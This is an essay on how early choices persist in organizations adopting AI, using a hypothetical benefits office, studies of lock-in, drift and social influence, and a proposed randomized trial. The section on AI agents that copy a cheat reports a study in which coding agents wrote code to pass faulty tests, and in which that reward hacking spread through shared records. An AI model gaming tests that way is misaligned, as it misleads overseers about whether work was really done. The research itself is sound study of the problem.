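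Sculley and colleagues at Google wrote in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that "changing anything changes everything." If one input to a model changes, retraining alters the weight the model gives to all the others, so nobody can improve one part in isolation. They thought the same held for settings and the choice of training data. Their slogan is an exaggeration, since adding a source field to a form doesn't change what a model reads. They also warned that retraining can make hand-picked thresholds wrong, and suggested recalculating them from examples kept out of training. This would fail in office B if the examples came from its uncorrected files.

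AI agents that pass work to one another can create such links without anyone deciding on them. According to *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026), one agent's plan can become the structure of a task, and an entry in the system's memory can become what the system treats as true from then on. If an agent in the benefits office once noted that an employer pays weekly, other agents might apply that to every later payslip from that employer, though no clerk ever approved it.

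### The gap between offices A and B over time

Office B misses 64 more errors a month than office A. Suppose both offices reconsider their arrangements once a year. The gap after five years depends on the loop gain, the factor that multiplies the gap each year.

| Loop gain | At the start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 64 | 45 | 22 | 11 |
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
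| 1.3 | 64 | 83 | 141 | 238 |

The last figure is possible only if A improves. Each office has 400 errors a month that it could miss, so if A kept missing 208, the gap couldn't exceed 192.

If the gap shrinks by 30% a year (a gain of 0.7), B still misses about 2,100 more errors than A over the five years, compared with 3,840 if the gap stays the same and about 6,900 if it grows by 30% a year. An early choice can therefore hurt many claimants even when it has no lasting effect on the office.

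Two responses probably determine the gain in an office like B. For every extra error that B misses, let c be the number of errors it prevents the following year because it found out. Let f be the number of further errors it lets through because its records looked good and it cut back on checking. Then

g = 1 − c + f.

If B learns of 40% of its extra errors, prevents one error for each it learns of (c = 0.4), and is only slightly misled by its records (f = 0.1), the gain is 0.7. If it learns of only 10% (c = 0.1) and cuts reviewers because its records look clean (f = 0.4), the gain is 1.3. Nobody seems to have measured c or f in a real office. Appeals and spot checks raise c, provided the office has staff to act on them. Judging the AI by the number of logged corrections raises f.

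The gain can change over time. B might watch the new system closely for two years, with a gain of 0.7, and then stop thinking about it. The gap would shrink to 31 errors a month and stay there. How long an organization keeps adjusting a new technology therefore matters a good deal.

### When organizations stop adjusting

*Windows of Opportunity* (Tyre and Orlikowski, 1994), the best-known field study of this question, examined how three manufacturing and service organizations adapted new technologies in their operations. It found a burst of exploration and modification after the technology arrived, followed by a long period in which little changed. Many researchers had assumed that users improve a technology gradually, as a learning curve suggests. Tyre and Orlikowski's summary for managers, *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations* (MIT Sloan Management Review),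 reports that effort and attention fell dramatically after "the first few months of use".

Tyre and Orlikowski report that organizations often built unresolved problems into their routines, so a fall in effort does not necessarily mean that users had fixed everything worth fixing. People turned their attention to regular production and began to take the technology for granted, along with the habits around it.

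The window could reopen, and later changes came in spurts when something unexpected happened or users discovered something new. In office B, a local newspaper might report that a family lost its flat over a misread payslip. For a few weeks afterwards, the manager could probably get money for reviewers that she would have been refused a month earlier. The organizations' later changes are evidence against lock-in under its stricter definitions, because they returned to old problems without replacing the technology. However, an office that waits for a surprise may not act until someone has been harmed.

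The study covered only three organizations, too few to establish how long the window usually lasts, and it is more than thirty years old. Some later work describes adaptation as more continuous. Orlikowski and Hofman (1996), in *An Improvisational Model of Change Management*, recommended managing new technology through repeated experiment and learning, because nobody can plan all the changes in advance. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025), an insider's account of one organization, argues that AI models arrive unfinished, so users keep adapting them as a normal part of the work. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) also found repeated cycles of learning in organizations that adopted AI, although first experiences shaped how they adapted later.

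These findings are compatible with a short window if some things keep changing after others have settled. A clerk in office B can reword a prompt every week while the threshold, the entry form and the staffing plan stay the same. Her workarounds might even help keep them that way. If she keeps a private list of which entries came from the AI, she has less reason to complain that the form has no field for that information.

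AI may also create chances to revise early choices more often than older technology did, because each replacement model gives the office a reason to review its threshold and prompts, though much less reason to review the form. Pinning a model version removes some of these chances.

#### Collingridge's dilemma

A system is easiest to change in its early months, when people know least about what needs changing. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can't foresee a new technology's harmful consequences, and by the time they know them, so much depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, he noted that an early British royal commission on the motor car worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

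Suppose the window in office B closes after three months and a typical appeal takes six. The first solid evidence about the threshold would arrive three months too late. B could get evidence sooner by rereading a sample of accepted documents from the first week, or it could keep the threshold easy to change until the appeals came in. Collingridge generally favoured the second approach, arguing that people who have to decide in ignorance should prefer options whose mistakes they can detect quickly and correct cheaply.

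The dilemma doesn't apply to every choice. An office can foresee from the start that it may later want to know where its entries came from. And some settings remain easy to change after their effects are known, as the default number of opioid tablets did.

### Piloting before committing

A pilot is the usual way to find mistakes before much depends on them. Suppose organization B is designing how AI outputs will enter its case files. If B builds the design into all its systems and the design turns out to be wrong, undoing it will cost $600,000. If B tries the design on one team first, undoing a mistake will cost $50,000, but the delay will cost another $50,000 whether or not the design is wrong.

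Let q be the probability that the design is wrong. On average, building it in at once costs $600,000 × q in corrections, and piloting it first costs $50,000 + $50,000 × q. The pilot is cheaper when q exceeds 50,000/550,000, or about 9%. At a 5% chance of error, the pilot costs an average of $52,500 and building at once costs $30,000. At 20%, the pilot costs $60,000 and building at once costs $120,000.

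This assumes the pilot would reveal the mistake. If it revealed only half of all wrong designs, B would be justified only if the chance of error were at least 18%. A three-month trial on printed payslips would provide little evidence about handwritten letters, and none about whether reviewers become less attentive after two years.

The example leaves out that AI will probably be better by the time the pilot ends. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) includes this in a model with two dates. At the first, a company can deploy an AI system fully, run a pilot or wait. At the second, it sees how much AI has improved. If it piloted or waited, it can then deploy or decline. In each period, the company's earnings from a deployed system equal its skill with AI multiplied by the quality of the AI available to the company.

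Let m be today's AI quality and M next period's, with an average of μ. The company's skill is k, deployment costs I, and δ discounts future earnings. With the economic scale of the task set to 1, the three options are worth

Deploy: k × m − I + δ × (k + d) × (m + ρ × (μ − m))

Pilot: −p + δ × the average of max((k + l) × M − I, 0)

Wait: δ × the average of max(k × M − I, 0)

Here d is the skill the company gains from running a full system, l is the skill it gains from a pilot, and p is the cost of the pilot. The share of future progress that a system installed today can absorb without a second round of implementation costs is ρ. Modular design raises ρ because it lets engineers replace the AI model without rebuilding the prompts, connectors and checks around it.

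With Tewari's illustrative values, in which today's AI quality is 1, the options compare as follows.

| Expected AI quality | Progress absorbed (ρ) | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 20% | −0.174 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Wait |
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
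| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

A pilot is better than waiting when the skill it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. Waiting is best when the system would be rigid and AI is unlikely to improve enough to make that skill worth the cost. Immediate deployment is best if the system can absorb enough of the coming progress. In this example, it must absorb at least 66% when expected quality is 1.4, 48% at 1.8 and 73% at 2.4. The requirement falls at first because a flexible system gains more from better AI, then rises because better AI makes the pilot even more valuable. Faster progress can therefore be a good reason to delay a full commitment.

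Greater uncertainty about how much AI will improve, even if the average expected improvement stays the same, also favours piloting and waiting. A company that hasn't yet deployed can choose not to if progress disappoints and can still benefit if AI turns out better than expected, while one that has already deployed is equally exposed to gains and losses.

Lessons from a pilot matter only if they still apply after the model changes. An impressive demonstration built around one product adds little to l. For the benefits office, a well-checked test set and a list of the documents that need human judgment would add far more than prompts fitted to one model.

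Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI companies, presents the numbers as illustrations, not estimates. The model also has gaps that matter here. A company that deployed a rigid system can't scrap it and pay for a better one, which makes early deployment look worse than it is. The model overstates the advantage of modularity by treating it as free. It leaves out harm to people outside the company, and because it has only two dates, it can't represent path dependence over several generations of AI. It also assumes that a company can abandon a pilot freely, but if the clerks in the pilot team have learned one product's quirks and trained their colleagues, the pilot may itself become the early choice that nobody reconsiders.

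### Irreversibility without switching costs

Another 2026 model, in Banerjee and Singh's *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, assumes that an organization gives each task to whichever person or AI system does it at the lowest cost, including a penalty for risk. If the AI's cost never rises, people's costs and the organization's constraints stay fixed, and switching costs are negligible, then a task that has gone to an AI never returns to the person who did it. Banerjee and Singh call this result the "irreversibility of automation", but it differs from lock-in because the task stays with the AI only while the AI remains the lowest-cost option.

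The organization in this model is free to go back but never has a reason to, so it isn't locked in the way an organization is when it has a reason to go back but doing so costs too much. Its decisions aren't path-dependent either. They depend only on present costs, so two organizations with the same costs would make the same choice whatever they had done before.

Suppose a clerk handles a document for $2.50 and the AI for $2.00, including the cost of errors. The office switches to the AI. Two years later, new kinds of documents raise the AI's cost to $2.80. With no switching costs, the office would immediately hand the work back to its clerks. But if it has let them go, and hiring and training new ones would add 60 cents a document, a clerk now costs $3.10. The office stays with the AI, even though clerks would have been cheaper if it had kept them. This lock-in comes from the switching cost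 that Banerjee and Singh set aside.

The paper presents its result as conditional and lists changes that could return a task to people, such as better-trained staff, a riskier AI or new regulation. It also lists switching costs, which seems odd because these usually discourage people from changing back. The result may well describe tasks that AI does better every year, but it gives no reason to think that an organization couldn't reverse a bad decision to automate.

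### Measures that keep a choice open

Dekker hopes that people will retract small steps easily, but to do so they must notice that a step was wrong and still have the means to retract it. Judging a sample without AI helps them notice. Every month, an experienced clerk in office B could reread a random 300 accepted documents without seeing the AI's answers. This would take about 30 hours and would also give her practice working unaided.

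Such a sample detects large changes much better than small ones. If office B's usual eight or so errors a month doubled, the clerk would probably notice within two or three months. But with the same sample in office A, a clerk would find about six errors a month. After a year, the totals would be 96 and 72, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in sixteen. Office B could easily learn from its sample that some errors get through without learning that its threshold is poor. Whether sampling stops thresholds from slipping in real offices remains untested.

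Requiring the office to choose its threshold again on a fixed date has a more mixed record. Tyre and Orlikowski found that attention comes in bursts, so a date might trigger one, although the triggers they observed were surprises and discoveries. The committees that kept reconsidering the jackscrew's greasing interval had no record of wear to guide them, and they only made the interval longer. Dates can also slip, as NASA's deadline for its foam study did.

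Revisiting the decision is therefore likely to help only if there is new evidence and the safer setting takes effect by default. B could decide in its first week that the threshold will rise to A's level after twelve months unless the manager can show from the sample that the lower one is good enough. For the rule to work, B would also have to set aside money for the extra 100 hours of review a month.

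Keeping the AI's drafts is more urgent than sampling. An office that starts sampling in its third year can still sample older documents, but it can't recover discarded drafts, as the Draft One case showed. There is little evidence, though, that keeping drafts makes anyone safer, since a draft protects people only once someone compares it with the final record. Drafts also contain personal information that the office must protect and may have to hand over in a lawsuit.

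The evidence for rehearsing an exit is mostly indirect. Surveys of companies that swapped models suggest that moves often go worse than planned, but don't show whether a rehearsal would have helped. A case from the British health service at least shows the value of a working alternative. *Analysing the role of complexity in explaining the fortunes of technology programmes* describes hospital clinics that saw patients over Skype. An automatic upgrade stopped the software from working on clinical computers until an administrator re-authorized it, so staff held some of the remote clinics by telephone. Those staff still knew how to use a telephone, but Office B's clerks might struggle to read documents unaided if the AI failed after three years in which none of them had done so. Spending one morning a quarter without the AI would show how many documents they could still get through.

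The same case shows how a safeguard can make repairs harder. The health service required formal approval before anyone installed or upgraded software, which kept things simple for IT managers but complicated them for front-line staff. Similarly, an office that requires three signatures to change its threshold protects against someone loosening it carelessly, but the rule also causes delays when the threshold urgently needs tightening. The office would do better to require the signatures only for loosening.

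Outside reviewers have been better at finding problems than at getting organizations to deal with them. British police chiefs raised their facial recognition threshold after outside tests, but only for a month. Outsiders can also come to share the organization's view of what is normal, as the regulator's people on the jackscrew committees seem to have done. A reviewer from another benefits office, such as A, might be useful to Office B because they would be surprised to see only 10% of documents go to review, which B's staff have got used to.

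### The cost of keeping every option open

Keeping choices easy to change has drawbacks, even if nobody ever changes them. Tewari notes that modular software can be slower, more complex and more expensive to run, and that a pilot without a rule for ending it can become a permanent expense. An organization that treats everything as provisional also loses the benefits of routine. *Integrating new practices*, a study of how hospital innovations become routine, describes a final stage in which staff no longer see the practice as new. Some nurses, for instance, regularly used "teach-back", in which patients explain their instructions in their own words. The hospitals wanted this practice to become hard to dislodge. Office B should want the same for its monthly sample, which would otherwise be easy to drop in a busy month.

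The sample takes 30 hours a month. Checking 300 documents from a second supplier each quarter adds an average of 10 hours a month, and having reviewers read one document in ten before they see the AI's answer adds 5. If the office also has clerks accept every AI output as a labelled suggestion, that adds 56, for a total of 101 hours a month. This is about as much time as B spends on all its reviewing. With the same time, B could adopt A's threshold and close the 64-error gap immediately.

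B can save more than half of this time by having the software record each entry's source automatically. The remaining 45 hours could instead be spent on about 450 extra reviews, which would catch about 29 more errors a month, or about 1,700 over five years. If the sample, the rehearsals and the unaided reading lowered B's loop gain from 1.3 to 0.7, they would prevent about 4,800 errors over the same period, clearly a better use of the time. If the gain would have been 1 without them, they would prevent about 1,700, no more than the extra reviews.

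## Which account fits the evidence

Whether office B's safeguards are worth 45 hours a month depends on how early choices affect later margins. The four accounts described so far differ on three testable questions.

| | Do near-identical organizations diverge? | Does undoing the choice undo the effect? | Is the later margin predictable from the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos-like sensitivity | Yes, but they keep coming close again | There is no lasting effect to undo | No |
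| Path dependence with several end states | Only near a dividing line, and then they stay apart | Early on, yes; later the organization slides back | Only as odds |
| Lock-in by switching cost | No, the gap stays as large as the choice made it | Yes, once somebody has paid | Yes |
| Plain persistence of defaults | No, the gap stays as large as the choice made it | Yes, quickly and cheaply | Yes |

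Suppose office B adopts A's threshold after five years. If the old threshold was a default nobody had reconsidered, the gap of 64 errors a month closes as soon as someone changes the setting. If a switching cost was the obstacle, the gap closes once B has hired and trained more reviewers. If B has settled into one of several end states, it returns to the old threshold within a year or two, because its reports, targets and habits still suit it. If offices were chaotic, A and B would already have changed places several times. A difference can also fade without anyone undoing it, and some of the evidence suggests that this happens.

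The questions need separate answers because organizations can diverge sharply and still be easy to correct. Hila illustrates the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds with a party where nobody has started dancing and each guest joins in once enough others have. Suppose ten reviewers decide whether to skip checks in the same way. One skips even if nobody else has, another skips once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on up to nine. Soon all ten are skipping. A neighbouring office has the same mix of people, except that the reviewer with a threshold of one has a threshold of two instead, so only one person ever skips.

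Yet the manager of the careless office only has to persuade the reviewer who first stopped checking to start again. The reviewer who would skip checks only if nine colleagues did then sees eight skipping them and goes back to checking. The one who needed eight then sees seven and does the same, and so on until the whole office is checking again.

### The tests applied to five cases

Bias fell when British police chiefs raised the threshold for facial recognition searches, but they returned to the old threshold within about a month. The reversal resembles an organization returning to an end state, but it doesn't show that another end state exists. All the forces share one threshold, so there is no similar force that started with a strict one to compare them with. If every force would have demanded more leads wherever it started, the early threshold doesn't explain the outcome. Laboratory tests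 show that the threshold largely determines the rate of false matches, which counts against chaos as an explanation.

The switching-costs account best fits the evidence from model swaps. Most companies that replaced a model needed weeks of extra work, and the Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude, but they completed the change. "Lock-in" is therefore too strong a word for most of them. The evidence on effort is reasonably good, but the evidence on safety is very thin because neither the surveys nor the Pentagon's officials compared harmful errors before and after the swaps.

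The colonoscopy studies suggest that skill loss mostly reverses when doctors stop using the AI. That is weak support for path dependence among people who already had the skill, although the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a lasting loss. An office that no longer employs anyone with the skill is worse off, but it could still hire an experienced reviewer from elsewhere, so it faces a switching cost. If every office in the region had let its experts go, there would be nobody to hire, but researchers haven't yet followed an organization to that point.

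Missing drafts don't fit any row of the table. An office can easily start keeping drafts, as it can change any default, but it can't recover the old ones. Their loss is permanent without the self-reinforcement that path-dependence theorists require. It is unknown whether anyone has come to more harm as a result.

Data feedback could fit several accounts, depending on its strength. The theorem on repeated retraining shows the first model's influence fading when the feedback is weak. In the policing simulations, the eventual outcome depended on the early records only if the two areas had equal crime rates. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) adds a model of N agents, people and AI systems, that learn from one another's beliefs. If λ₁ and λ₂ measure how far each side trusts the other, the critical quantity is

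(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With eleven agents and both trust levels at 0.3, the loop gain is 0.9. In 15 simulated runs at that value, the group's belief moved towards the truth. At 1.1, every run settled on something false. The threshold is 1, so raising both trust levels from 0.3 to 0.32 would cross it. This supports a threshold in loop gain, but the outcomes depend on how much the agents trust one another, which can change at any time, and no early choice is involved. Nearly all the evidence on data feedback comes from simulations like these.

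None of the five supports chaos, though this may partly reflect a lack of data. Detecting chaos would take a long series of measurements from many similar organizations.

### One history per organization

The main obstacle to choosing between the accounts is that each organization has only one history. Nobody can rerun the same five years at office B with a different threshold. Comparing B with other offices would help, but investigators usually arrive only after something has gone wrong, then work backwards from the accident to an early decision that seems to have led to it.

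Investigators who look for a careless early decision after an accident would probably find one even if early decisions had no effect. Suppose every office makes 20 small choices in its first weeks, and each has a 10% chance of looking careless to someone who knows that an accident followed. The chance that all 20 look sound is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12%, so in the other 88% of offices an investigator can point to at least one careless-looking choice. Just as many accident-free offices would have made choices that would look careless after an accident, but investigators don't examine those offices.

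The historian of science Peter Galison has studied air accident reports as a form of historical explanation, and describes tensions in them between competing standards for explaining an event. An inquiry into the benefits office would face a similar choice. It could name the threshold that a manager picked in the first week, which would give readers a clear cause and something to fix. Or it could describe the budget, the appeals backlog and the ministry's targets, which might be more accurate but would not single out any one decision.

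Dekker seems to accept much of this. *Drift Into Failure by Sidney Dekker*, the reader's notes on the 2011 book, describes drift as "a construct in retrospect", or at most one that outsiders can apply, and says people inside the organization can't see it. They are adapting to whatever has just happened, and a later observer reads a direction into the story. Code Arcana's *A review of Drift Into Failure* reports that Dekker also considers root cause analysis inherently flawed for large, complicated systems, because no single faulty component is to blame. That view is hard to reconcile with tracing an accident to one early choice. Dekker could answer that a starting condition contributes to an accident without being its root cause, but then every other contributing condition deserves the same attention.

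#### Criticism and defence of drift

*The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), a position paper, goes further than Dekker's concession. It attacks the "New View" of safety, the school of thought with which Dekker is most closely associated. It argues that no peer-reviewed empirical evidence shows whether any of the school's propositions are valid, and that nobody knows whether the approach reduces incidents or injuries. It adds that the New View has no practical methods of its own and uses traditional ones to solve actual safety problems. The paper criticizes the school as a whole, and a lack of evidence for drift does not disprove it. But the complaint about missing tests is fair, since the best-known support for drift consists of accident histories.

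A 2025 blog post, *fallibility realised is not drift into failure*, makes the narrower objection that a case study of the 2010 explosion at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine accepted Dekker's idea without question and then fitted the disaster to it. The post is polemical and rejects most conventional thinking about the causes of accidents, so it is weak evidence against the study. But the danger it describes is real, because a researcher who starts from a disaster and looks for small, reasonable-seeming steps will find some in almost any organization.

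The best defence is that some of the steps were recorded before the accident. Dated documents show that the greasing interval for the airliner's jackscrew grew from 300 hours to about 2,550. Anyone could have plotted that trend in 1996, although its meaning became clear only in hindsight. In a 2014 article, Dekker and a co-author asked how well existing theories, including those of high-reliability organizations and resilience engineering, can track the erosion of safety margins over time. That is the right question, because a theory that could track erosion would no longer depend on hindsight.

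To make the defence testable, a researcher would have to choose the measure beforehand, such as the share of documents that reviewers check. She would record it in many offices, including those that never make the news, and see whether the offices where it fell went on to harm more claimants. The jackscrew case can't provide that comparison, because other maintenance intervals presumably grew over the same decades without causing a crash, and people don't write books about those.

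### Experiments that rerun history

Researchers can run the same history several times if the "organization" is small enough. In the best-known attempt, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the band and song names. The others entered one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song began with zero downloads in every world.

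The worlds came to favour different songs. The best songs, judged by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. In a second experiment the site listed songs in order of popularity, and the results became more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues noted that the winners in any one world would seem predictable in retrospect, because the visitors appeared to agree about what was good.

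This is the clearest demonstration that near-identical groups can diverge. The worlds had the same initial conditions and diverged because different people happened to arrive first. That makes it a case of early path dependence rather than sensitive dependence on initial conditions.

#### Whether the worlds would have stayed apart

The divergence may not have lasted. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) reanalyzed the data by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds across the two experiments, popularity followed quality more closely in the later half. In the first experiment, the average correlation between popularity and quality rose from 0.63 to 0.78, compared with about 0.79 expected if choices were based on quality alone. In the second, where popular songs were at the top of the list, it rose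 from 0.57 to only 0.66, compared with an expected 0.75. Correction was therefore slower or weaker where the site promoted popular songs more.

Van de Rijt gives an example of how correction can erase an early lead even though the lead influences everyone who chooses later. Suppose 15% of people would choose an option on their own, but 95% of the first visitors happen to choose it. If the share in each later group is halfway between 15% and the overall share that group sees, 55% of the next group choose the option. The group after that sees an overall share of 75%, and only 45% choose it.

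His own experiment ran longer. People chose between two options on seven subjects, including wallpaper, music and a visual puzzle. One version gave the less-liked option a false lead of about 110 votes to 10. The better-liked option won every time. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues likewise concluded from an experiment that social influence doesn't have to make markets unpredictable.

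*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) shows when a bad start can last. Let d be how strongly people prefer the better option when both are equally popular, and M be how much the chance of choosing an option jumps when it goes from slightly behind to slightly ahead. If M is larger than d, the worse option can keep a majority indefinitely.

Suppose that when half of office B's clerks skip a check and half do it, a new clerk has a 40% chance of skipping, so d is 60% minus 40%, or 20 points. Her chance rises by half of M if skipping becomes slightly more common than checking, and falls by half of M if it becomes slightly less common. Suppose also that the size of the majority makes no further difference. If M is 30 points, her chance is 55% in an office where most clerks skip and 25% in one where most check, so the first office settles at 55% skipping and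 the second at 25%. If M is 10 points, the chances are 45% and 35%. Fewer than half of new clerks would then skip even in an office where most clerks already do, so the skipping majority would eventually disappear and every office would end up at 35%.

Three earlier sets of experiments covered 57 questions. The less appealing option finished ahead at least once on 27 of the 28 questions where M exceeded d, and on 5 of the other 29. Some of those leads might have disappeared in a longer experiment. Even so, this result is the most useful for telling the accounts apart, because an office could estimate M and d and learn whether it has one end state or two.

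*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a related threshold. Suppose each new clerk looks up three earlier cases at random, then follows the majority with probability p and does the opposite otherwise. If p is below 5/6, the office ends up evenly split between checking and skipping, whatever the first clerks did. If p is 0.9, it settles at about 85% of one and 15% of the other, and early luck helps decide which is more common. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 is therefore enough to make the first clerks' choices affect the long-run split.

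These experiments apply only partly to organizations. The participants were strangers who made quick choices and lost nothing by ignoring the crowd. Van de Rijt deliberately excluded settings where an option becomes more valuable as others adopt it, or where the alternative becomes hard to obtain. Both happen in office B, where the staffing plan depends on the threshold. The results suggest that imitation alone often won't sustain a bad practice. If one lasts for years, an investigator should look first for whatever makes it hard to abandon.

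#### AI agents that copy a cheat

Researchers can rerun something closer to office work with AI agents, because they can start thousands of identical ones. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass a test and allowed agents to report the fault instead. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

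Withdrawing the approval undid only part of the effect. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. The effect of warnings depended heavily on timing. After an honest teammate's warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it hadn't.

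The effect disappeared easily, although the evidence so far resembles an early choice that is easy to prevent and hard to reverse. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from a single planted cheater to 30% of the others within four rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

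The result applies most directly to organizations whose AI agents read one another's work. If an agent in a benefits office guessed a missing date and the software marked the file as complete, other agents that saw the file might start guessing too. Removing the guessed date from what they read might work better than marking it as wrong, though Vaid leaves that to future research. The choice of model could matter more than anything that happens in the first week, because Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

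The experiments had no human participants, and every task was a programming problem. Clerks remember what they saw the day before, so a bad example might last longer among them. But they also know that a real person's rent is at stake, and they can ask a colleague whether a shortcut is allowed. Neither the agents nor the music listeners had budgets, contracts or staff to lay off, which are the things most likely to keep an office from changing its early choices.

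### Which early choices were avoidable errors

A choice that lasts and does harm may still have been reasonable at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis warn that the plausible claim that early choices last does not support the much stronger claim of third-degree path dependence, that those choices were avoidable errors. They say that explaining a second-degree case, in which nobody could have known better, requires "the history of our ignorance", a record of what people wrongly believed when they chose.

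Discarding the AI's drafts of police reports is the strongest candidate for an avoidable error. Axon chose this design deliberately, although it could have stored some of the text and could easily have foreseen that people would later need to find out who wrote what. The design spares police and prosecutors trouble over disclosure but disadvantages defendants, and Liebowitz and Margolis count the gains and losses of everyone affected.

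The Pentagon's dependence on Claude only partly qualifies, although its chief technology officer called relying on a single model a mistake. Claude was at first the only model approved for classified networks, so users there had no alternative. The Pentagon could have planned an exit from the beginning, but few people would have predicted that the government would ban an American supplier it had just hired.

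Clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy before 2025 could not have read the studies on skill loss, so any harm from failing to schedule practice without it is second-degree at most. An office that starts today can read those studies and has less excuse for not scheduling practice. Writing prompts to suit one model is usually first-degree path dependence, because the prompts make it harder to switch models but are useful in the meantime.

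The British police knew about the bias from the test results when they returned to the lower threshold. Whether that decision was an error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense depends on how many of the matches lost at the higher threshold were real suspects.

Office B's threshold is a similar case. B's manager didn't know how many errors her choice let through, which suggests second-degree path dependence. But Liebowitz and Margolis say that an error is avoidable if somebody had the necessary information or could have obtained it. An experienced clerk could have reread 300 accepted documents in 30 hours. If that sample would have justified A's threshold, given a sensible estimate of what a misread payslip costs a claimant, B's manager made an avoidable error by not checking.

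### A study that could decide the matter

A large benefits agency could run the missing experiment when it introduces a document reader in many offices at once. It could randomly assign 90 offices that have never used AI to three groups of 30. The strict group has reviewers check 20% of documents throughout, as A does. The early-loose group checks 10% in the first year and 20% from then on. The late-loose group checks 20% in the first year, 10% in the second and 20% again in the third. All the offices use the same product and receive updates on the same day. The agency pays for the extra reviewers whenever an office has to check more documents, because otherwise the study would mostly measure differences in the offices' budgets.

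The important comparisons come in the year after each loose period, when the group that has just tightened and the strict group both check 20%:

- If the threshold was only a default, the loose offices match the strict ones within weeks.
- If switching costs were the obstacle, they match once the new reviewers have learned the job.
- If there are several end states, a gap remains. It should also be larger in the early-loose group than in the late-loose group if the first year really is special.
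- If offices are chaotic, the groups being compared have similar averages, and an office's position in one year says almost nothing about its position a few years later.

In the fourth year, each office would choose its own threshold. If the offices that began loosely went back to 10% while the others stayed at 20%, that would be good evidence for more than one end state. If all of them loosened to about the same level, Rasmussen's account of a common drift towards the boundary would fit better.

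The offices' own logs couldn't settle this, because an office that checks less also records fewer errors. Instead, outside clerks would reread 300 random entries from each office every month, without knowing which group the office was in. They would report any errors so that claimants got their money. Managers wouldn't see the totals until the end, since a manager who knew her office's error rate might change more than the threshold. The agency should also add some known misreadings to the work of the offices' own reviewers, to find out whether a year of light checking had made them less attentive.

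Suppose similar offices typically differ by about 30 missed errors a month for unrelated reasons. With 30 offices in each group and a year of samples, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a remaining gap of 28 errors a month, a little under half of the original 64. Detecting a smaller gap would require more offices. The rereading alone would take 2,700 hours a month, the work of 22 or 23 full-time reviewers.

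Some officials would object to deliberately giving claimants weaker protection. But sensible managers already disagree about whether 10% or 20% is right, and the agency could set an error rate at which any office has to tighten immediately. Two emergency departments in California accepted a similar but smaller trial, letting researchers randomly change the default number of opioid tablets.

Four years may still be too short, because a gap that looks permanent after one year could close after five. The music experiments ended while the worlds were still becoming more alike. Ninety offices would also be far too few to study disasters as rare as the loss of a space shuttle.

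Keeping drafts would be harder to randomize, but a California law allows a rough comparison. The state now requires police departments to keep the AI's first draft, while departments in many other states still use software that discards it. Researchers could check reports from both groups against the camera recordings for errors, then count how many of those errors had been corrected a year later.
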